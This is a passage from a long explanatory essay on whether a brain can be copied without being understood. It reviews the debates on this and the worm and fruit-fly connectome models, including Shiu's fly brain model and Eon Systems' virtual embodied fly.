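When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some of the audience said they had once had the same idea, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain varies its responses, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and evolved instead of being designed. A chip can run any program, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", and it changes with learning.

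Jonas and Kording expected such objections and argued that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and researchers can reach every part of it. A brain's spare circuits, for example, make the effects of damage harder to interpret.

Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, outside the processor, so nobody could have found them by studying the processor alone. An animal's skills depend on its own wiring, so studying that wiring may reveal more about its behaviour than studying a processor reveals about a game. Jonas and Kording themselves mention that removing a single neuron can greatly change what a worm or a fly does.

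Other critics reject the idea that the brain is a computer. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, from a 2026 book, Brette argues that a brain can't literally be a computer because nobody can program it. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) suggests that the big brain projects may rest on a false premise. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain, like a chip, consists of modules made of smaller modules. These doubts make the chip a weaker test of the standard methods, but they give no reason to think that those methods work better on brains.

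Lindsay proposes artificial neural networks as a fairer test. They learn, and their units combine many inputs roughly as neurons do, yet researchers can record and alter every unit. Since nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task, researchers have to check an explanation by using it to predict the results of new experiments. In these networks, a unit's strong response to one kind of stimulus matters much less than expected, and stronger responses sometimes go with worse performance. This counts against a common method in neuroscience, which has long treated such responses as a sign of a neuron's importance.

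### When the field knows more than anyone in it

In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, Yarkoni wonders why neuroscientists who could recite facts about their own brain region for weeks insist that the field knows almost nothing. He thinks they are confusing the field's collective knowledge, which can keep growing, with what one person can absorb, which hardly changes. When neuroscientists say that "we" don't understand the brain, they often mean that they personally have questions they can't answer. He expects their successors in 2118 to say the same, however much the field has learned. He also warns that neuroscientists may spend money on questions the field has already answered.

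Yarkoni's example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people in a scanner have no task and let their minds wander. Researchers have linked it to remembering one's own past, imagining the future and thinking about other people. Most who study it would say they don't know what it does. Yarkoni replies that it supports thinking about whatever people think about when left alone, and that this is already a good answer.

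Researchers who find this unsatisfying want to know why these regions are involved and what single computation unites them. Yarkoni doubts that any single computation does. He compares the network with general intelligence, the statistical factor that appears because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many unrelated causes can produce such a pattern, and nobody has found one gene or brain feature that accounts for much of it. The network, too, may appear as a unit only because of how researchers scan people and compare the results. The real causes would then be thousands of details about cells and connections, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

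A reader objected that even partial, unsatisfying explanations give researchers tools for the levels above and below, so the field does come to understand more. Yarkoni agreed that the network was worth studying. He was warning only those who expect to find a simple explanation if they persist long enough.

His claim that no such explanation exists is a guess, supported mainly by the comparison with intelligence. His proposed answer also explains little by Marr's standard, because it describes roughly what the network is for and leaves out the procedure. But he gives forecasters a good reason not to estimate current knowledge by asking neuroscientists how much they feel they understand. Neuroscientists can also feel they understand something when they don't, since, as Lindsay notes, the pleasure of understanding is often hard to tell from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

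Whether one person can understand the whole explanation matters little for replicating a brain. Lazebnik pointed out that engineers who share a precise language can design an aircraft together even if none of them is a genius. Software can also store details that nobody remembers. Even if trained networks have no compact description, as Timothy Lillicrap and Kording suspect, a team could still copy such a network.

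A team replicating a brain does need a way to divide the work. Engineers can design separate parts of a processor because they know what each part receives and what it must deliver. According to Jonas and Kording, neuroscientists don't generally know this about brain areas, and even specialists disagree about where one area ends and the next begins. The team would also have to find out why a copy malfunctioned. If thousands of the copy's settings were slightly wrong, the team would face the same problem as Lazebnik's biologists with their badly tuned radio.

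### Humphries's three conditions

Mark Humphries argues in *The limits of neuroscience* (The Transmitter) that fully understanding the brain depends on three conditions, all of which he doubts: that there is a finite amount to know, that people can get access to it, and that they can understand what they find.

Humphries bases his doubt that knowledge is finite on the physicist David Deutsch's argument that every good explanation raises the question of why things are that way and not another. On access, he imagines that a full explanation requires recording a large fraction of a human brain's neurons while stimulating many others. If light were the only way to do this, it would scatter and heat the tissue, and lenses placed deep in the brain would destroy neurons. On whether we could understand the brain, he cites the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks human minds may be no more able to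 grasp consciousness than an armadillo is to grasp mathematics.

Humphries then multiplies the probabilities. Even if each condition has a 79 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are is

**0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.49**

so people would more likely than not fail to understand the brain. He chose 0.79 to make this point, not as an estimate. The multiplication also assumes that the conditions are independent. If people are more likely to get access to knowledge when there is a limited amount of it, for instance, the combined chance is higher.

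Copying a brain requires only a weak version of the first condition. Deutsch's chain of "why" questions may never end, but people copying a brain can stop asking them once they have listed every detail they need to reproduce. That list is finite at any chosen level of detail.

Copying a brain requires access to its details, because nobody can reproduce a detail that hasn't been measured or inferred. But copying may require less access than Humphries imagines, particularly if software learns to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, as Schons hopes. Engineers who only want to match the brain's abilities need even less access.

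The third condition, in the form that worries McGinn, matters least for replication. A team could build a copy without explaining consciousness, though it might then be unable to tell whether the copy was conscious. The team would still have to know which biological details to include and how to check that they work together.

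## Must a brain be understood before it can be copied?

Copying a brain probably doesn't require a theory of how it thinks, but it does require good models of the brain's cells, measurements that a wiring map doesn't contain, and a way to tell a good copy from a bad one. Most of the dispute is about how hard these are to get.

### Cell models instead of a theory of thought

Linden thought uploading was far off partly because consciousness, perception and decision are still mysteries. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that copying a brain doesn't require solving them first, only good enough models of how each brain cell's output and internal state change in response to its input signals. If the models are good and connected in the right way, the copy will perceive and decide as the original does, even if nobody can explain how.

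Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe any such system with two rules:

**next state = f(inputs, current state)**

**output = g(current state)**

For a neuron, the state includes its voltage and anything else that affects its next response, such as how recently it fired. The modeller has to find *f* and *g*, but can do so without knowing what the neuron contributes to thought.

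Neurons of the same type can share these rules, which makes the job much smaller. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) report in *Connectomes* that researchers have sorted thousands of neurons in the fly's visual system into a few hundred types. Each neuron still has its own connections and current state, which researchers must measure or infer separately.

Similarly, a game written for a 1980s console can run on a modern laptop if a program called an emulator imitates the console. The programmer who writes the emulator must know how the console's processor responds to each instruction, but doesn't need to know how any of the games work. The emulator also leaves out the processor's electronics, since only their effect on the stored information matters.

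The blogger Lincoln Cannon used the same reasoning against Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), writing of human brains that "we need only scan and model them". He expected scanners to capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, and gave functional MRI as an example. It was a poor example because functional MRI still can't distinguish single neurons, but his argument would work with any scanner that could.

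### Scan, translate, run

After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what this approach would involve. In their roadmap, a team first scans a preserved brain finely enough to see its thinnest fibres. Software then turns the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing every cell, finding the synapses, identifying each cell's type and estimating its settings, such as the strength of each synapse. Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

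How much the team has to scan depends on the level of detail in the model. The roadmap lists eleven levels.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions or whole brain regions, treated as modules |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged particles through) in each part of a neuron |
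| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Also proteins: how much of each there is, how they fit together and where they are in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum effects |

A modeller who understands the brain better needs less data and computing power to copy it. The modeller can treat a brain region as one module only if they already know what the region computes. Simulating the region molecule by molecule requires mainly knowledge of physics and chemistry, but also an enormous amount of data and perhaps a computer that nobody can build.

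In an informal poll, most people at the workshop guessed that a copy would need a level between 4 and 6. Two hoped that a simpler model would do, and two thought that the first copies might need some features from levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence because the roadmap names only 13 participants, and several of them, including Hanson, already advocated the idea.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish detailed knowledge of the brain, such as how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, from functional understanding, which is knowing why it is organised that way. They argue that a team could have all the detailed knowledge without learning how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. For example, if the brain links the features of an object by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, an accurate copy would produce the rhythm even if its makers had never heard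 of it. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

The word "necessarily" matters, because the roadmap also says that nobody can copy a brain without some functional understanding of it. A team needs theories to recognise which data matter, and some knowledge of the brain's higher-level activity to test the copy.

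Randal Koene, a workshop participant and the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", thought the document wasn't really a roadmap. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he said it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and neglected system identification, which means working out what a component does by comparing its input and output signals. He cited Berger's hippocampus chip as proof that this can work. Researchers would divide the brain into small pieces, find each one's function in the same way, and connect the results. Koene's plan doesn't need a theory of thought either, but it depends on recordings from living tissue, and those cover only a tiny fraction of any mammal's neurons.

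### Bird anatomy and flight

Allen and Greaves thought that copying a brain would require knowing how its parts work together as well as having a map of them. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared the task to simulating a bird's flight, for which "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient".

They are right about the diagram, which shows where the muscles attach but not how hard they pull, how far the feathers bend or when the nerves fire. But these are facts about the parts, and someone who had them all, along with the physics of air, wouldn't need a theory of flight. A computer could calculate the forces on every feather, and the virtual bird would fly. Engineers built aeroplanes because they worked out the principles of flight long before they could model a bird in such detail. With brains, the details may be easier to get than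 the principles.

This reply doesn't rebut a version of Allen's argument summarised by AI Impacts. Even with good scans, people would have to understand how the brain's parts behave. They understand little of this, and their understanding isn't growing exponentially. Hanson accepts that a copy needs models of the parts but is more hopeful about getting them. He wrote in 2011 that researchers already had pretty good models of some cell types and just needed equally good models of the others. He didn't say how many types remained or how long the work would take.

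### Who decides what to leave out?

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee criticised the comparison between copying a brain and emulating old software. He argued that old games run perfectly on new machines because engineers built the console to a specification that defines which details matter, so a programmer can reproduce those exactly and ignore the rest. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers have to guess which ones matter. Lee expected the small errors in each model neuron to accumulate, as they do in a weather forecast, until the copy went badly wrong.

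Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution, like a designer, had kept the brain's signals separate from most of the other things going on inside it. The brain, unlike the weather, needs this separation because it processes signals, and a signal processor is useless if every stray change in its chemistry alters its output. As evidence, Hanson pointed out that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He added that 200,000 people had artificial ears, which work without reproducing most of the ear's biology.

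Lee (2011) explained in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* why the ears are a bad example. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a device that does the ear's job in a different way, without scanning and copying an ear. This is possible only when people know what the job is, and nobody can specify the brain's job in that much detail.

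Lee's own example, protein folding, has held up poorly. He argued that computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes, even though biologists knew a protein's ingredients and the chemistry that folds it. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting many of those shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from more than 100,000 known structures instead of simulating how each protein folds. Brain modellers would like to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure in the same way, but they have far fewer examples to learn from. The 75,000 mouse neurons with both recorded activity and a wiring map are a start, though they all come from visual areas of one animal's brain.

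A reader of Overcoming Bias offered a better counterexample to Hanson. Adrian Thompson had used an evolutionary process to design circuits on reprogrammable chips, and one circuit came to depend on stray electrical effects that a human designer would have treated as faults. Evolution therefore doesn't always keep signals separate from other physical effects. But a brain has to keep working through fevers, injuries and the death of some of its cells, so natural selection should usually have favoured sturdier designs.

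Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as an open question, which they call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom. They can't do the same for turbulent water, because tiny swirls affect large ones. The brain might be closer to either. Experimenters can influence an animal's perceptual decision by stimulating one neuron, so small events in a brain sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that copying a brain is infeasible if the finer details matter at every level. The only way to find out is to model small pieces of tissue at several levels and compare each model with the real tissue.

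Lee's comparison with the weather also sets too high a standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so no copy will match its original forever. Sandberg and Bostrom would accept errors smaller than the brain's own noise, because the copy would still do something the original might have done. One of Lee's readers said he didn't care whether his copy would choose cornflakes or porridge three months later. Hanson requires even less. He wants copies that can do people's jobs, and for that a brain that works as if on mild drugs would be good enough. But consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. If every model neuron fired slightly too easily, the errors would add up, and the copy might have a seizure.

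### The same wiring can behave in different ways

After choosing a level of detail, modellers still have to find values for the model's parameters, many of which a wiring map does not provide. This parameter problem arises even in a circuit of three neurons.

Suppose that neuron A fires when a shadow falls on a fish, and neuron B fires when the water nearby moves. Both connect to neuron C, which makes the fish flee when its total input reaches 1. If both synapses have strength *w*, then

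**input to C = *w* × number of neurons firing (A, B or both)**

| Which neurons fire | Fish 1, *w* = 0.6 | Fish 2, *w* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, stays | 0, stays |
| A or B alone | 0.6, stays | 1.1, flees |
| A and B together | 1.2, flees | 2.2, flees |

Fish 1 and Fish 2 have identical wiring, but Fish 1 flees only when a shadow and moving water come together, whereas Fish 2 flees from every passing cloud. The number of contacts between two neurons gives a clue to how strong their connection is, but Kyllmann and Keesey warn that synapse counts don't translate directly into strengths. The wiring map also doesn't show how easily neuron C fires. If C needed an input of only 0.5, Fish 1 would flee from clouds too.

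Recordings can help only if they include the right situations. A researcher who recorded only when a shadow and moving water came together would see C fire in both fish and couldn't tell the two fish apart. Switching on A alone would reveal the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons because passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings.

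A third fish, Fish 3, has synapses with a strength of 0.9. It behaves exactly like Fish 1, because one synapse is still too weak to make C fire. Suppose a neuromodulator then strengthens every synapse by 20 per cent. The strength rises to 0.72 in Fish 1 and 1.08 in Fish 3, so Fish 3 starts to flee from clouds and Fish 1 doesn't. A copy of Fish 1 with the settings of Fish 3 would pass every test in normal conditions but fail as soon as the neuromodulator arrived.

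Real circuits have the same problem, which *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) calls degeneracy. Very different settings of a neuron can produce much the same output, and the paper describes this as ubiquitous in biological circuits. The networks in the paper change their rhythm when the neurons' settings change, although the wiring stays fixed.

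Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem in larger artificial networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain with a complete wiring map. They gave a second network, the student, the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher. But recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to a summary from the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), and their theory can help choose which neurons to record.

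This is encouraging for efforts to copy a mammal's brain, since recording all of its neurons may be impossible. But a small sample might not be enough for a real brain, which may contain mechanisms that the student network lacks.

Modellers can also narrow the settings by using what they know about a circuit's task. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model that had to follow the fly's wiring and also detect motion, and the two requirements together produced detailed predictions of how neurons respond. This approach uses an understanding of the circuit's function to make up for missing measurements, and the function of most of the human cortex is much harder to specify than that of a motion detector.

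A brain's wiring contains a good deal of information about its activity. In *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, a simple model based on a condensed wiring map accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the similarity between neurons' activity. The full map accounted for only 56 per cent, so some of the fine detail may be unnecessary for this purpose. However, knowing which neurons behave alike is not enough to predict what each will do when conditions change.

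### How would anyone know that a copy was wrong?

A copy with the wrong settings might fall silent, or it might behave normally for a week and then go wrong. A team with no theory of what the brain should be doing might not notice the fault, or might not know where to look for it.

Modellers can test a copy against the original brain without a theory of how that brain works. They can hold back some of the recorded activity and see whether the copy predicts it. They can also give the copy a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the copy has kept the trained response, a test that doesn't require knowing how the brain stored it.

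They also describe increasingly demanding standards for a copy. The copy should first produce ordinary brain states, such as deep sleep and waking, and then the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. A copy of an individual should resemble that individual's brain more than any other.

Researchers have to collect most of this evidence before the scan. They also haven't agreed on which tests a copy must pass. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard criteria among the field's main problems, and want to test how copies respond to deliberate disturbances. The fish with the wrong settings would fail such a test even though its everyday behaviour was perfect.

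Finding the fault in a copied brain is harder than noticing that something is wrong. If the copy of a trained animal forgets its training, the scan may have missed some synapses, the software may have estimated their strengths wrongly, or the model may lack a form of plasticity. Testing one part at a time would narrow the search. The roadmap recommends starting with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers can reach it easily and understand it fairly well. Deeper in the brain, they often don't know what signals a region should receive or send. They could still check individual neurons in the copy against recordings, but only the few that had been recorded. With fewer recordings, they would have to rely more on theory to find the mistake.

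### What copying needs, and what nobody knows yet

Zanichelli and colleagues name four kinds of biological detail that a faithful copy may or may not need.

- **Gap junctions** are channels that let current pass directly from one neuron to another. Maps of the fly brain don't include them. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits, says in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that a map of chemical synapses alone can miss many parallel pathways.
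- **Glia** are brain cells other than neurons. Some of them regulate how synapses transmit signals and change. Kyllmann and Keesey think that they may help explain why individuals with similar wiring behave differently.
- **Neuromodulators** mostly act outside the synaptic map. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used data on which genes are active in the worm's cells to work out where some of these chemicals probably carry signals. Such a map shows which cells could respond, but not how much of the chemical reaches them at a given moment.
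- **Particular proteins**, such as receptors and ion channels, affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Electron microscopes reveal little about them. Koene guessed that researchers would study each kind thoroughly in samples of tissue and wouldn't have to map every protein in a whole brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle these questions in worms, larval zebrafish and flies. Researchers would measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same animals, then determine which details a model needs before anyone pays for similar measurements in a mouse. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) adds that a human copy might still depend on inferring what some neurons do from their structure and molecules, however powerful computers become.

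| Knowledge that copying needs | Knowledge that it can do without |
|---|---|
| How each type of cell turns inputs into outputs and changes of state | How all the cells together produce thought |
| Which neurons connect, and how strongly | Why evolution connected them that way |
| How easily each neuron fires, and how neuromodulators change this | A summary of the whole brain that one person could grasp |
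| How experience changes synapses | What any particular memory is about |
| Which details affect the result | The details that don't |
| What the original did, in enough situations to test the copy | A theory of consciousness |

A forecaster can set a threshold for copying more easily than for understanding, because most of the knowledge in the left-hand column consists of things people can measure or count. But the usual growth curves, for papers, recorded neurons and mapped neurons, leave out how fast researchers are learning to model each type of cell and how soon they will know which details they can ignore.

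## What have models of whole worm and fly nervous systems shown?

A computer model built almost entirely from a fly's wiring map predicts which neurons make the fly feed or groom itself, and about nine in ten of the predictions researchers tested were right. The same approach has worked much less well in the worm *C. elegans*, although the worm has only 302 neurons and researchers published its wiring in 1986. No model reproduces everything either animal does, and the models don't learn or remember as the animals do.

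### Forty years with a map of the worm

John White and three colleagues mapped the worm's wiring from electron microscope images. Their map of the nerve cord along the worm's belly had a major gap, which other researchers filled in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

Modellers could not build a working model because they lacked the settings that a wiring map leaves out, not because computers were too slow. Schons estimates that one 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, cite a 2013 warning by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that nobody could work out the activity of even two neurons from a wiring diagram alone.

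Getting those settings from a worm is harder than its small size suggests. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it can move freely. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Critics of brain emulation often ask why nobody has emulated a worm, and Schons gives these recording problems as part of the answer.

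### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on under a laser and glow when active. They held each worm still, aimed the laser at one neuron for up to half a second while filming the others, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. Every worm has the same neurons, and coloured markers show which is which, so the team could pool results from 113 worms. The pooled results covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all pairs in the head.

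In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. This happened more often when the two neurons were directly connected. But in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, the team was confident that the second neuron did not respond.

A signal can also reach a neuron through other neurons, so testing the wiring fairly requires more than direct connections, and the team simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and used data on gene activity to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. They then stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. They scored the match with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming the average response for every pair. The simulation scored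 below 0. The team then used software to find the strengths and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but stayed poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides that drift through the tissue to cells the neurons don't touch. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In the experiment, all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that can hardly release neuropeptides, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and thinks there are probably many more. Some of the signals arrive in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them as slow background changes.

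The wiring had some predictive value, since neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly. The simulation relied on timing assumptions that may be wrong, and the engineered worms are less healthy than normal worms and crawl at most a fifth as fast. Neither problem explains RID's effect on neurons that it barely connects to.

The team's measurements of how neurons responded to stimulation predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms better than the wiring did.

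### Virtual worms

OpenWorm, an open project to build a virtual *C. elegans*, started long before anyone had such measurements. Its contributors built a model body from known facts about muscles and the physics of swimming, and began listing the ion channels in each neuron. Haspel and colleagues admire the attempt, but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". Because of the parameter problem, the contributors could not fill the gap by adjusting the model's neurons until the virtual worm swam properly, since many different settings produce the same movement.

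In 2024, Zhao and colleagues built a more complete virtual worm by joining a data-driven model of the worm's brain to a body in a simulated environment. It zigzags towards an attractive substance much as a real worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues count such models as real progress, though each one reproduces only specific behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a smaller model, limited to a core set of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. It also simulates Randi's experiment by stimulating one model neuron at a time, which is a stricter test than watching a virtual worm crawl.

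### A plan to measure every neuron's response

Haspel and colleagues, including Konrad Kording, who also worked on the microprocessor experiment, propose to collect the missing data and learn how each neuron turns its inputs into an output. Randi's team could not measure this because they stimulated only one neuron at a time, and some neurons may respond only to a combination of inputs.

Haspel and colleagues plan to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch, so that a flash of light activates about two random neurons per worm. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope, flash the light and film every neuron. They estimate that one machine could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider enough to cover all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons in the worm. Randi's atlas already includes about a quarter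 of these pairs.

Larger combinations of neurons are harder to test. A worm with 302 neurons has about 4.5 million possible groups of three, and testing one group per worm would take one machine 90 years. In most of those groups, the three neurons don't all send signals to the same cell, so not every group needs testing, but the modellers would still have to find rules that work for combinations they never tried.

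Under the proposal, a model succeeds if a thousand simulated worms react to stimulation as a thousand real worms would, including the differences between individuals. The model would have to crawl, feed, defecate, lay eggs and mate. It would not have to learn, because the recordings would last only minutes. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Kording, 2025) repeated the call to study a whole nervous system this way, again starting with the worm.

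### A fly brain made of identical neurons

With so little success in a worm, modellers had reason to expect worse from an animal with more than 400 times as many neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried it with about the simplest model possible. They took some 127,000 neurons from FlyWire's map of a female fly and gave every one the same properties. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when its voltage gets high enough:

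**rate of change of voltage = (synaptic input − height of voltage above rest) ÷ 20 milliseconds**

In the model, each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires and resets when it reaches −45. Each spike raises the synaptic input of the neurons it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the neuron is inhibitory. This change fades within a few milliseconds. A resting neuron therefore fires if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. The team classified neurons as excitatory or inhibitory using software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter.

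The 0.275 is the only number that the team adjusted. They took the others from earlier experiments and models of the fly.

A hungry fly extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, when it tastes sugar. The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest part of the proboscis. MN9 fired in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same mix of strong and weak connections, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The response therefore depends on the fly's own wiring.

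They then tested the model on real flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, and checking whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95 per cent. That figure overstates the model's skill, because most types do not move the proboscis, and predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more impressive that the model predicted movement for 11 types and was wrong about only one.

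Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the 106-type screen, the figure is 84 per cent.

Some of the model's successful predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to stop it responding to a strong taste of sugar. When the team activated these neurons in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar but still extended it to strong sugar. The model also predicted that water and sugar signals share much of one pathway. When the team silenced the sugar neurons of real flies, fewer of them extended the proboscis to water.

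The team then tested whether the model worked for grooming as well as feeding. A fly cleans its antennae when neurons at their base detect movement. Stimulating 147 of these neurons in the model activated the four kinds of brain neuron that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. One of the four kinds receives direct connections from two groups of antennal neurons, with 103 synapses from one group and 78 from the other. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would. The second group probably also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

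The model's failures also followed a pattern. Every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect if the neurons it inhibits are already silent. In a real brain, where many neurons are always active, silencing one inhibitory neuron can let another cell fire. This is probably why the model missed the role of a neuron called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, a neuron that real flies need for feeding. Further experiments suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

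### Teaching the wiring to see

Shiu's model gives all neurons the same properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, by Lappalainen and colleagues, lets the properties vary between types of neuron and finds them by training the model on a task. The model covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections, in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Because neurons of the same type share the same properties, the model has just 734 numbers to adjust, compared with well over a million without the wiring map.

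The team showed the model clips from an animated film and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small extra network could estimate motion in the clips from the simulated neurons' activity. They used no recordings of real neurons in training. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies.

Thirty-two types of fly neuron are known to respond more strongly either to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer. Taken together, the ten models predicted the correct response for all 32. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the cells that detect motion.

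The models needed both the training and the real wiring to predict activity well. Models with the real wiring but random settings still predicted whether neurons respond more to bright or dim stimuli, but they poorly predicted which direction of motion a neuron responds to most. Trained models that had only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

The wiring diagram and the task together did not always determine how a cell would behave. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies, but only some of the 50 trained models reproduced this. In others the cell preferred downward motion or had no preference. The models with the correct answer had an average error of 5.297 on the task, compared with 5.316 for those with the opposite answer, so a network can detect motion almost equally well when a key cell prefers the wrong direction. A single recording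 of the real cell is enough to rule out the wrong models, and the remaining models also have the correct settings for two of the neurons that feed into it. This supports the hope that a few well-chosen recordings can replace a complete one.

### Did the fly really beat the worm?

Sebastian Seung, who helped lead the FlyWire project, told The Transmitter that models like these are starting a new field, "connectome-based brain simulation". The models achieved more than many neuroscientists had expected from a wiring map.

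However, the fly model faced an easier test. Randi's team asked how strongly each neuron in the worm's head responds to each of the others. Shiu's team mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits, each with a clear input and output. They did not trust their model to predict how fast neurons fire, so they never tested those predictions. Nobody has stimulated a fly's neurons one by one and recorded all the rest. Such an experiment may show that the fly model predicts most of the brain badly.

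The animals themselves may also differ. Randi and colleagues point out that neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works well across a tiny worm but may be slower and weaker in a larger brain. If so, wiring should explain more of what happens in a fly, and perhaps in a mouse, than in a worm. But fly neurons also use neuropeptides, as Usnea shows, and Shiu and colleagues expect their model to fail wherever these signals matter a lot.

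A forecaster who assumed that a complete wiring map was enough to copy a brain would have wrongly expected a copied worm in the late 1980s. But the fly model of 2024 was useful even without detailed measurements of every neuron, so a forecaster who considered those measurements essential would have been wrong too.

### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The virtual fly's brain is essentially the 2024 model by Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering.

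Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method and makes much more modest claims. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program stimulates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then converts the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left", and moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The body's new contacts determine the next input to the brain model.

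| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | The connectome of a female fly |
| Properties of brain neurons | One set of values for every neuron, as in Shiu's model |
| Vision | Real wiring with trained settings, but hardly any effect on behaviour |
| Links from the virtual world to sensory neurons | Chosen by hand, using earlier experiments |
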